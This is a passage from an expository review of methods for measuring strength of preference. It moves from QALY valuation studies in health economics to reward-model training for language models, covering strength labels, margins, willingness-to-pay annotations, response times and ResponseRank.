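Across all 243 possible states, the values anchored on the worst state differed from modelled trade-off values by 0.06 on average. For the 17 states in the trade-off task, the relation was nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.98.

A correlation this high is less impressive than it sounds, because any sensible method will produce values that rise together when the states range from mild pain to severe problems of every kind. Stolk and colleagues also had the students rank the 17 states and converted each state's average rank into a value. These values agreed almost as well with the time trade-off, with an intraclass correlation above 0.96, even though a state's average rank depends on which other states are in the set.

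Particular steps can still differ a great deal. Severe pain was valued well below severe mobility problems with some other difficulties in the time trade-off, but above them in the choices. Suppose a treatment costs £150,000 and relieves someone of severe pain for ten years. It gains 5.7 QALYs at about £26,000 each using the trade-offs, and 3.6 QALYs at about £42,000 each using the choices anchored on the worst state. The first cost per QALY is within NICE's range, but the second is well above it.

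Rowen and colleagues made a similar comparison for asthma, using a questionnaire with five levels each of worry, breathlessness, symptoms from pollution, disturbed sleep and limited activity. In interviews, 307 people valued 99 states with the time trade-off, and 263 people, many of them from the same group, answered a postal survey with six choices between states and two involving death. The researchers fitted the choices with Thurstone's link function instead of the logistic one. The table shows how far each method's values were, on average, from the average trade-off values, which ran from 0.39 to 0.94:

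| Method | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Anchored on dead | 0.093 |
| Anchored on the worst state | 0.075 |
| Mapping from 10 states | 0.057 |
| Mapping from all 99 states | 0.054 |
| Hybrid models using all 99 states | 0.052 to 0.055 |
| Model of the trade-offs alone | 0.056 |

Even when mapping used only ten health states, it was as accurate as a model fitted to the trade-offs themselves. The average for every state except the worst came from about 20 people, so some of the remaining difference must be due to chance.

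Rowen and colleagues also tested whether the relation was curved, and found that adding squared and cubic terms did not improve the fit. The straight line for all 99 states was

time trade-off value = 0.897 − 0.118 × distance below full health on the latent scale

and it accounted for 63% of the variation in the averages. So the relation was roughly linear, but with a good deal of scatter.

The line stops at about 0.90 at full health instead of reaching 1, as if having any health problem lowered utility by 0.10 before counting its severity. Stolk and colleagues' model of their students' trade-offs has a drop of the same size. Anchoring on the worst state leaves out this drop because it draws a straight line from the worst state to 1. This explains why it overestimated most states in the asthma study, and probably much of why the Dutch students' choices gave higher values than their trade-offs.

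Choices can't easily show whether the drop from full health is real. Everyone prefers full health to any illness, so the model has to use choices between imperfect states to estimate how far each one is from full health.

### How much the anchor matters

Here are the values of the worst state in the three studies under the two simplest ways of anchoring:

| Study | Anchored on dead | Anchored on the worst state's trade-off value |
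|---|---|---|
| Dutch students | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Asthma | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Barcelona | 0.10 | −0.54 |

The two anchors agreed for the Dutch students. In the asthma study, anchoring on dead gave a much lower value than the time trade-off, and in Barcelona it gave a much higher one, so no constant correction would make the two anchors agree.

Changing the anchor hardly affects comparisons between two improvements in health, because it multiplies both values by about the same factor. It does affect comparisons between an improvement in health and a longer life. When the Barcelona choices are anchored on dead, an extra healthy year for one person is worth as much as relieving about five people of extreme pain for a year. With the trade-off anchor, it is worth as much as relieving about three people.

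The Barcelona trade-offs were a poor anchor. The interviewers thought that many people had not answered properly, and a state with worse anxiety or depression was valued higher on average (−0.15) than the milder one (−0.40). The model fitted to these answers gave even the mildest problems values near 0.55. Making the values from the choices match the model's value for the worst state therefore still left a typical difference of 0.21 between the two sets of values across all 3,125 states.

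Researchers have not settled on a method for placing pairwise choices about health on the utility scale. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, tried four methods for the children's version of the EQ-5D, including a visual analogue scale. At a later workshop described in *Valuing EQ-5D-Y* (2022), experts agreed that the choice task was working well, but were divided about how to anchor its results. They also agreed that researchers should not use the time trade-off to value only the worst state. *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong* (2026) used the time trade-off to value ten states.

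### An easier case than judging answers

Health economists have much better data for this purpose than AI developers usually do. Stolk and colleagues also collected about 4,000 choices from the Dutch public to estimate just 11 weights. On average, more than 60 people judged each pair. The researchers selected informative pairs with a computer search, and they altered nine pairs in which one state was better in every respect where the two differed, since nearly everyone would have chosen it. Preference datasets for language models mostly have one judgment per pair and include many pairs with an obvious winner.

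A short list of attributes also lets us check the model. If the log-odds for pain and for immobility don't add up when a state has both, either the link function is wrong or the effects of the two problems are not additive. In one pair used in Barcelona, the first state was extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression, with moderate problems otherwise. The second was being unable to walk, wash or carry out usual activities, with moderate pain and severe anxiety or depression. The published coefficients predict that 31% of people would choose the second state, but 85% did. Free text has no such list, and two answers may differ in a way that no other pair in the dataset does.

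Even these experiments produced some strange results. In the asthma study, people seemed to prefer having a few symptoms from air pollution to having none, and the difference was statistically significant. Rowen and colleagues suspect they used too few pairs or didn't design them well.

The time trade-off is also a biased standard of comparison. When Lipman and colleagues corrected it for loss aversion, its values fell. The Dutch students' choices gave values that were mostly higher than their trade-offs, so if the correction is right, those choice-based values are even further from what people want. People don't have to give up years of life when they choose between two states, so their choices may avoid this bias, but anchoring on a trade-off value reintroduces it.

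None of these comparisons tests whether the values predict choices between gambles. Rowen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model of people's rankings, anchored on dead, predicted average standard gamble values reasonably well for two other questionnaires. This is encouraging for estimating risk utility from simple choices, although standard gamble values are probably too high themselves.

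## Can annotators report strength directly?

In many preference datasets, annotators already report how much better the winning answer is by picking a phrase such as "slightly better" or "much better". Developers have tried several ways of using these labels in training. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for each improvement. Direct reports like these could distinguish cases that look the same when annotators only choose between answers. For example, nearly everyone rejects an answer with a spelling mistake and an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, but an annotator can call the first difference slight and the second large.

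### Labels and margins

When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it subtracted a margin, m, from the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version set m at 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

In the earlier example of 100 similar pairs, annotators chose the concise answer 80 times, and the best gap without a margin was 1.4. A margin of 1 on every pair raises the best gap to 2.2, and margins of 2 and 3 raise it to 3.1 and 4.1. Each step up the list of labels therefore adds about one point. This assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "significantly better", but the labels only give an order. If annotators reserve the top label for differences ten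 times as important as slight ones, the margins are badly wrong.

NVIDIA tested margins on its own data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected three to five judgments of each pair, on a scale from "slightly better" (1) to "much better" (3) in either direction. They also tried multiplying the ordinary loss by the strength, which is like including a "much better" pair three times. The table shows the resulting reward models' scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2:

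| Loss | Starting from a language model | Starting from a model of helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Strength ignored | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Strength as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Multiplying the loss worked best, but it doesn't specify how large a gap should be. In the example with 100 pairs, it would count every pair three times, including the 20 exceptions, so the best gap would stay at 1.4. It gives strong preferences priority only when the reward model can't fit everything. RewardBench also checks only whether the better answer scores higher, so these results show that strength labels can improve the ranking, but not that they make the gaps more accurate.

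Margins have had a modest effect on finished systems. Khorasani and colleagues added equally spaced margins to DPO and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. The version with margins won 50.6% of comparisons for a 1-billion-parameter model and 54.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Only the second figure is distinguishable from an even split. Their best method won 65.3% with the larger model, but it also adjusted for answer length and learned a scale for each prompt. Without the learned scale, it won 56.6%.

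Another option is to define the labels numerically in advance. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. Training can then aim for a reward gap of log(75/25), or 1.1, instead of widening the gap indefinitely. But this makes the label an estimate of how many people would prefer the answer. An annotator following the instruction would have to give the spelling mistake and the dangerous dose the same label, because nearly everyone would reject both.

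Some developers collect strength labels but barely use them. Liu and colleagues note that for Llama 3, Meta treated the two strongest labels as the same and discarded pairs with weaker labels.

### Learning where the labels fall

Afsharrad and colleagues let the training data determine the steps. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Their model assumes that an annotator perceives the reward gap with some logistic noise and picks a label according to which thresholds the perceived gap exceeds. If t is the threshold for "better", then

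P("better" or a stronger label) = σ(gap − t)

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 for "slightly better", 1.5 for "better" and 4 for "much better". If the gap is 2, the model predicts "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 50% and "slightly better" 20%. The remaining 18% is split between ties and preferences for the other answer. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together to make the observed labels as likely as possible, so the steps between labels can have different sizes.

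This removes the assumption of equal steps. But the gaps and thresholds are still measured in units of noise, as Bradley-Terry scores are, so they would grow if annotators merely became more consistent. The model also uses the same thresholds for every prompt. An annotator may call one limerick "much better" than another, meaning only by the standards of limericks. The model would then treat that difference as if it were as large as the difference between a safe and a dangerous dose.

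Another problem is that the top label, "much better", has no upper limit. Annotators would give it both to an answer that avoids a fatal error and to one that avoids being useless, so the label doesn't show how much larger the first improvement is.

The labels also don't necessarily fix the overall scale. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that if a model already fits every label, scaling it up always lowers the loss, as with Bradley-Terry scores. They therefore added a penalty for large thresholds, which keeps the scale finite.

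They compared their method with margins, multiplied losses and numerical labels like those of Liu and colleagues, using three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version that uses the same thresholds in both directions had the highest average in seven of the twelve comparisons, one of the older methods did in four, and another version of ordinal regression did in the remaining one. This improvement in ranking is useful but inconsistent.

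Predicting the strength label itself is a more direct test. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs with seven possible labels, including a tie, the reward model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and was within one level 72.5% of the time. A reward model trained with margins did much worse, at 16.1% and 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted thresholds to its scores.

As a baseline for these figures, always predicting a tie would be exactly right for about 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs, which are ties, and within one level for about 55%, since another 33% are slight preferences. Ordinal regression clearly beats this baseline, so it has learned something about strength. The reward model trained with margins falls below it, which suggests that its reward gaps are a poor guide to the strength labels it was trained on.

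Another experiment suggests that standard benchmarks don't measure whether a reward model has learned strength correctly. The researchers randomly moved every training label one level up or down, which made the labels less accurate about strength but never reversed a preference. The average score on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They interpret this as robustness to mistakes, but it also means that a reward model can score just as well with much less accurate information about strength.

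They also report that ordinal regression made errors less severe. When the ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored the worse answer higher, the average gap was 3.8 points, compared with 0.5 for ordinal regression. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two models may use different scales. The penalty keeps the scores from growing in one model but not in the other, and dividing all of a model's scores by ten would make its errors ten times smaller without improving the model.

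### Do annotators mean the same thing by a label?

Annotators agree only moderately about strength. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. The original HelpSteer2 labels scored 0.49. They then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed by more than two levels, which raised agreement to 0.84. Dropping ties raised it to 0.88. The higher figures describe only the labels and pairs they kept, so they don't show that a new annotator would agree.

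The labels also vary between groups of annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered judgments of about 40,000 pairs from more than 6,400 people for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. On general, scientific and coding prompts, the most common labels were around "better" for one response or the other. On prompts in languages other than English, the labels clustered around a tie, but a different company supplied those annotators. The researchers suggest that the company that supplied the other annotators may have trained them to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

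Neither explanation is enough by itself. The company that provided the stronger labels had also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, whose labels clustered around a tie. The coding prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, a developer who multiplies the loss by strength will give multilingual prompts less weight, perhaps only because annotators used the labels differently.

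Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strength labels in HelpSteer3 contain information about other people's judgments. They set aside one annotator's label for a pair and kept the case only if all the others preferred the same answer. They then averaged the strength of the remaining labels and checked whether the held-out annotator had preferred that answer too:

| Average strength of the other labels | Held-out votes | Agreement |
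|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the top and bottom groups was 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). In a larger sample from the same dataset, the difference was 4.20 points. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger labels predict more reproducible preferences, but warn that this doesn't show that the steps are equal or that the labels are calibrated as probabilities. They add that the test can't distinguish a larger difference in value from a less noisy judgment.

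Even the limited conclusion is doubtful, because the dataset's filter makes this result almost inevitable. HelpSteer3 also keeps the three most similar labels and drops pairs on which they differ by more than two levels. Individual annotators can't choose a tie, so opposing labels can survive only if each is "slightly better". If one of the other annotators chose "better" or "much better", a held-out vote for the other answer would have removed the pair. Agreement in the upper two groups therefore had to be 100%. The vote counts are exactly what we would expect if all 2,467 pairs had three labels and, in 118 of them, one annotator slightly preferred the other answer. Testing whether strength predicts agreement would require the labels that the filter removed.

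### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum argue that labels can't support trade-offs because 5 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as 1 out of 5, whereas five dollars is five times as much as one. They hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, and collected more than 25,000 judgments of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The annotators picked the better answer and then stated the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing.

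The annotators' valuations look sensible in the examples that Whitfill and Slocum drew at random from the high and low payments. One annotator valued an improvement at 6.34 when the better answer explained common data structures and the worse one was only a spreadsheet error message. Another improvement got 0.13 when both answers correctly explained what a nuclear family is and the better one was just more formal and informative.

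Whitfill and Slocum then changed the DPO loss so that the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards would match the payment, w:

loss = (reward gap − w)²

Under ordinary DPO, every pair has equal influence on the policy at the start of training, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Under the new loss, a pair with a payment of 6 initially has six times the influence of a pair with a payment of 1, and a pair's influence drops to zero once the gap reaches the payment.

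They proved that rankings alone can't always identify the best model, but that payments can, given a payment for every pair of answers to every prompt. The proof assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the annotator. Under expected utility, this implies that the annotator is neutral towards monetary risk. Someone who would pay $10 for one improvement and $1 for another should then be indifferent between a 10% chance of the first and a guarantee of the second. A more cautious person might state the same two payments but refuse the gamble, so payments for guaranteed improvements don't by themselves reveal the utilities that determine choices under risk.

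### Do payments predict which model people want?

In the most convincing experiment, annotators judged pairs of models that gave different answers to only three prompts. For each pair, they ranked the answers to each prompt, stated their payments, and said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum then used either the rankings or the payments to find the best mixture of the two models, and checked whether it gave more weight to the model the annotator preferred.

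Payments led to the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for rankings. In 92% of the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the annotator liked the model favoured by payments at least as much as the one favoured by rankings. The annotator liked the model favoured by rankings at least as much in 33% of them. The payments therefore contained information about trade-offs between prompts that the rankings lacked. The comparison is fair because the annotators' choices between models didn't involve money.

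But the same people stated the payments and chose between the models, so some of the agreement may reflect a wish to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which could exaggerate the advantage. Since all three answers from each model were known in advance, the experiment tested whether people add up improvements, not how they would choose between gambles.

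The second experiment used a reward model's scores in place of human judgments. Payment-style training used the exact difference between the scores for two answers, while DPO used only which score was higher. The policy trained on differences got a 50% higher average reward than the DPO policy, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest for pairs with large differences in score.

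This shows that a training method can make good use of accurate distances, but not that people can supply them. The simulated annotator made no mistakes, and it reported distances in the same units that the researchers used to score the result. Its "true" utilities came from a reward model that Whitfill and Slocum had fine-tuned on their payment data, so they aren't independent evidence of what people value.

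The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real payments:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
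| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum interpret this to mean that training on payments sacrifices some style to fix more important problems. The pattern fits that interpretation, but the evidence is weak. Guessing would favour the preferred answer about half the time, so neither method had learned much about which answers people prefer. The table has no margins of error, and the style figures could come from a sample as small as nine, with six correct for DPO and five for payments.

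The results also varied substantially with β, which controls how far the policy moves from the original model. At a β of 0.01, training on payments favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both figures were 34%. When the results were weighted by payment, training on payments did better than DPO at all three values of β, so the direction of that result is more reliable than its size.

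### Do the payments measure value?

Whitfill and Slocum offer two further arguments that payments capture strength better than Bradley-Terry scores do. First, on held-out pairs, the policy trained on payments predicted payments with 55.92% lower squared error than DPO. They say the two errors would be similar if payments added only noise.

Comparing the two methods by squared error favors the one that trains on it. Suppose payments are 1 or 3 at random, whatever the answers are. A model trained to minimize squared error will learn to predict 2 every time, and its squared error will be 1. Another model whose gaps are also 1 or 3 at random, independently of the payments, will have an average squared error of 2. The first model's error is 50% lower, even though there was nothing to learn. Comparing how well each model's gaps correlate with the payments would be a better test.

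They also argue that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution of payments, and that the payments don't follow one. This isn't evidence against the model, because its logistic curve describes the noise when people judge a given pair, not how the gap in value varies from one pair to another. If every pair in a dataset had a true gap of exactly 1, people's choices could still follow the model perfectly.

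One weakness of the payments is that nobody had to make them, though Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues for the finding that hypothetical and real payments usually aren't very different. Exaggeration is a problem only if people exaggerate some improvements more than others, because doubling every payment leaves the ratios unchanged. They might, for example, name a large sum for a medical correction because it sounds important. Annotators may also find it hard to imagine paying anything for answers to other people's questions, which they have no use for themselves.

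The annotators' bonuses may have made this worse. The bonuses depended on agreement with other annotators, which encourages people to guess a typical payment instead of giving their own. Even so, the annotators agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

Annotators' valuations may also depend on how researchers ask for them. Whitfill and Slocum's dataset combines answers from annotators who stated amounts of money with answers from others who gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and rated the rest relative to it. In a health economics study by Krabbe and colleagues, students valued the same health states very differently depending on the method, and their answers were less consistent when they were asked about willingness to pay than when they were given standard gambles. Whitfill and Slocum don't report whether their two procedures give the same ratios.

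To make the annotators comparable, they suggest dividing each person's payments by the standard deviation of that person's payments. This is reasonable if some annotators name larger sums only because they are richer, but it also removes real differences in how much is at stake. Suppose one annotator sees medical prompts and states payments of $10 and $30, while another sees spelling corrections and states 10 and 30 cents. After rescaling, both annotators' payments become 1 and 3, which erases the hundredfold difference. This could happen in their training data, where each example came from a single annotator. Their theorem allows us to divide all payments by the same constant, but not to use a different constant for each group of prompts.

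### The case for comparisons

The usual reason for avoiding numbers is that people are bad at giving them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give a number for each item or to pick the item with the higher number from each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons, so that they could count errors in the same way:

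| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating the areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
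| Estimating the pitch of sounds | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster than scoring and had a lower error rate in every task. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so error in those tasks means disagreement between people. If people compared items by first scoring each one in their heads, the two error rates should have been about the same. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare items without scoring them first.

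A number still contains more information than a choice, so they also worked out when comparisons give better estimates of the items' values. For both kinds of judgment, the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of judgments and grows with the variance of the noise, so comparisons are better when their noise is low enough. But the guarantee for comparisons weakens as the range of values grows relative to the noise, because people then almost always choose the same item. It also assumes Thurstone's link function and a known noise level, the assumptions that turn choices into distances.

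The experiments are a good reason to prefer comparisons for finding the order of answers, but they didn't test the distances between answers, because converting the scores to comparisons discarded that information. Strength labels and payments also avoid much of the problem, because annotators still compare two answers side by side and then judge how large the difference is. This extra judgment seems to take little time. Scoring took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as comparing in the experiments, whereas Whitfill and Slocum's annotators reported that adding a payment to a choice took only 6–10% more time.

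Comparisons are worth keeping because they can reveal preferences that ratings miss. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 before comparing them. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, according to Wang and colleagues. A developer can use the choice to determine which answer is preferred, and the label or payment only to determine how strongly, so that a mistake about strength doesn't reverse the preference.

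Shah and colleagues recommend choosing between scores and comparisons by first collecting a few judgments of items with known values and measuring how noisy each method is. This works for circles and distances between cities, but nobody has a set of preferences whose strengths are already known. Developers therefore have to check people's reports of strength against other behavior, such as the choices between whole models in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment.

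## Can response times or annotator agreement stand in for strength?

Developers can also look for signs of preference strength without asking annotators extra questions. A website can record how long someone takes to choose between two answers, and if several people judge the same pair, developers can measure how often they agree.

*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) uses an example to show how response times can indicate strength of preference. Anne and Bob can each have $25 today or $40 in two weeks. Both choose to wait, but Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. Anne probably found waiting more attractive than Bob did, because people tend to take longest to choose between options they like about equally.

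### Why strong preferences are fast

The standard explanation in psychology is the drift-diffusion model. As someone compares A with B, evidence for one or the other adds up to a running total. The total starts at 0 and drifts towards A at an average rate of v, the difference in utility between A and B, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A if the total reaches a barrier at a, and B if it reaches −a. A cautious person has barriers further from 0 and so needs more evidence to choose.

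Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the formulas:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(2av)

average decision time = (a / v) × (share of choices for A − share for B)

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 2av. The second is what response times add. With the barrier at 1 and time in arbitrary units, they give:

| Utility difference, v | Bradley-Terry gap | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
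|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

The decision takes half as long at a gap of 10 as at a gap of 5, so response times could help most with the large gaps that calibration can't check.

Response times can also separate strength of preference from caution. Suppose two people both choose A 98% of the time, but the difference in utility is twice as large for the first person, and the second person's barrier is twice as high. The second person, who is more cautious, takes four times as long on average.

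However, response times, like choices, measure utility only relative to the noise. If the utility difference, the noise and the barrier all doubled, the choices and response times would stay the same.

### What times reveal when we don't know the noise

The drift-diffusion model makes specific assumptions about noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) ask what response times reveal without those assumptions. They assume only that a person's valuations vary around their true average, and that the person chooses faster when the difference between two options seems larger on a given occasion.

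Suppose someone chooses x over y 60% of the time. This doesn't prove that x is better for them on average. Perhaps x seems better by 1 on 60% of occasions and y seems better by 3 on the other 40%, which makes y better by 0.6 on average. But then the person would choose y very quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that x must be at least as good as y if, at every time t,

F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_x(t)

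Here p is the chance of choosing x, and F_x(t) and F_y(t) are the shares of the person's x choices and y choices made within time t. For every t, the person must choose x within that time at least as often as y.

If the noise is symmetric, the majority choice already shows which option is better, and response times can also rank options that the person never compared. Suppose someone usually chooses z over both x and y. For each pair, we find the time by which half of all repetitions have ended in a choice of z. If this is 3 seconds against x and 2 seconds against y, then z is further ahead of y than of x, so the person prefers x to y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that comparing average or median times can give the wrong answer, because those times don't account for how often the person chose z.

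If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, as in the Bradley-Terry model, we can use response times to predict how often the person would choose x over y. All three results require many choices between the same two options, which preference datasets for language models rarely include.

### Learning rewards from times

Other researchers have accepted the drift-diffusion model and used it to learn from fewer comparisons. Li and colleagues rearrange the formulas as

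v / a = (share of choices for A − share for B) / average decision time

and fit a utility function to the right-hand side. They tested this on three datasets of human choices and response times. For each participant, they fitted a drift-diffusion model, then used it to simulate new choices and times. Adding the times made it easier to identify the person's favourite option. In a separate simulation, the benefit was largest for strong preferences.

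*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) develops a loss function for reward models that doesn't require repeated judgments of each pair. It combines choices with response times and limits the effect of errors in predicting the average time. By the paper's formulas, measuring a Bradley-Terry gap of 10 as precisely as a gap of 5 takes about 150 times as many comparisons with choices alone, but only twice as many with response times.

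Their largest experiment used real image pairs from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. An existing reward model supplied the "true" utilities, and a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times. The new loss recovered the utilities more accurately than the ordinary loss. Like the simulations by Li and colleagues, this shows that the statistics work if people behave like the drift-diffusion model, but it doesn't test whether they do.

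Response times could also help when annotators disagree. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) consider anonymous annotators who each choose once between A and B. They prove that a weighted average of the votes, with votes for B counted as negative and faster votes given more weight, gives the average difference in utility between A and B. With the barrier at 1, their formula gives a choice made after 0.25 units of time a weight of 3, one after 0.5 units a weight of 1, and one after 1 unit a weight of 0.16.

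In the earlier Pell Grant example, the 20% of users who benefit from the information would choose so quickly under this model that their votes would outweigh the majority's. The weighted average would then give the correct figure of 3.2 units per user.

This assumes that everyone has the same barrier, which the method estimates from the data, so somebody who clicks quickly out of carelessness would count as caring a great deal. Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on people's choices between sooner and later payments, and it did as well as a version that was given the barrier in advance. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system can't always adapt to a new type of person from choices alone, but can if it also has response times.

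### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to work without an exact formula for response times. It assumes only that, among similar comparisons, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences.

It begins by grouping comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as those by one annotator on texts of similar length. A slow reader's times are then never compared with a fast reader's. Within each group, ResponseRank ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest, splitting the group if two times are tied. It then adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0, the anchor, at the bottom. This table adapts their illustration:

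| Comparison | Chosen | Response time | Rank | Possible utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 1.2 s | 1 | 1.7 |
| C or D | C | 1.7 s | 2 | 1.0 |
| E or F | F | 1.9 s | 3 | 0.9 |
| G or H | H | 2.3 s | 4 | 0.5 |
| Anchor | – | – | 5 | 0 |

Finally, a reward model learns scores for the answers. Each utility difference is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and training adjusts the scores to make the observed ranking as likely as possible under the Plackett-Luce model. With the differences in the table, the probability that the first comparison comes top is

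exp(1.7) / (exp(1.7) + exp(1.0) + exp(0.9) + exp(0.5) + exp(0)) = 41%

The model then removes that comparison and calculates the chance that the second-ranked comparison comes first among the rest, and so on. The anchor pushes the model to score the chosen option above the rejected one, because a negative difference would put the comparison below 0 and make the ranking less likely. If a group has only one comparison, the loss is identical to Bradley-Terry's, so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

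ResponseRank can compare gaps across prompts, which can't be done from ordinary choices without an assumption about noise. If A and B are answers to a medical question and C and D are answers to a spelling question, the ranking puts the medical gap above the spelling gap. A developer would need this comparison to tell Ana from Ben, and it would work if their speed reflects what they care about.

The ranking doesn't determine the overall scale, though. Doubling all the differences in the table raises the probability of the whole ranking from 4% to 12%, so if a model fits every ranking, training can keep widening the differences between its scores, as it can with a Bradley-Terry model.

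### Measuring distance separately from order

A model can order every pair correctly and still get the distances badly wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose the Pearson Distance Correlation, or PDC. To calculate it, we draw random pairs of items and find the correlation between

|u(X) − u(Y)| and |û(X) − û(Y)|

where u is the true utility and û the model's estimate. The bars mean that we ignore the sign, so the PDC measures only the sizes of the differences. A PDC of 1 means that the estimated distances are proportional to the true ones, apart from a possible constant, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. Changing the zero or unit of either scale makes no difference.

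Suppose the true utilities of three answers are 0, 1 and 3. Using each of the three pairs once, we get:

| Estimated utilities | Pairs in the right order | PDC |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 0, 2.9, 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.03 |
| 0, −1, −3 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |

The second model would pass any accuracy test, but it would wrongly rank the middle answer above a gamble with a 90% chance of the best answer and a 10% chance of the worst. The third model has the right distances but reverses every preference, so developers need to report accuracy alongside the PDC.

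### Experiments with simulated signals

In the first set of experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues simulated everything. They generated items with 20 random attributes, used a random neural network as the true utility function, and trained each model on up to 50 comparisons. Response times came from three different models, and five groups of comparisons had different baseline speeds, as if they came from different annotators. These are the averages over 100 runs with all the training data:

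| Source of choices and times | PDC, Bradley-Terry | PDC, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy Bradley-Terry reached with all of it. The improvement was smallest for the drift-diffusion model, which is the most realistic of the three and has the noisiest response times.

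Bradley-Terry did surprisingly well without noise, reaching a PDC of 0.53 even though noiseless choices on their own reveal only the order. This must come from how the reward model generalizes. The same attributes appear in many items, and the model tends to learn smooth functions of them, so a large number of rankings can constrain the distances.

A bad signal was worse than none. When the researchers shuffled the response times, the PDC fell to between 0.23 and 0.27. When they ranked all comparisons together and ignored differences in speed between groups, it was between 0.33 and 0.42. (Their text describes this version as slightly better than Bradley-Terry, but their tables show that it was worse.)

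They also trained simulated robots and a simulated car merging into traffic. Here the strength signal was the true difference in reward between two stretches of behaviour, so the rankings were perfect. ResponseRank led to a higher average final reward in three of the four tasks without added noise, but there were only five runs of each and most differences were within the margin of error.

### Experiments with human signals

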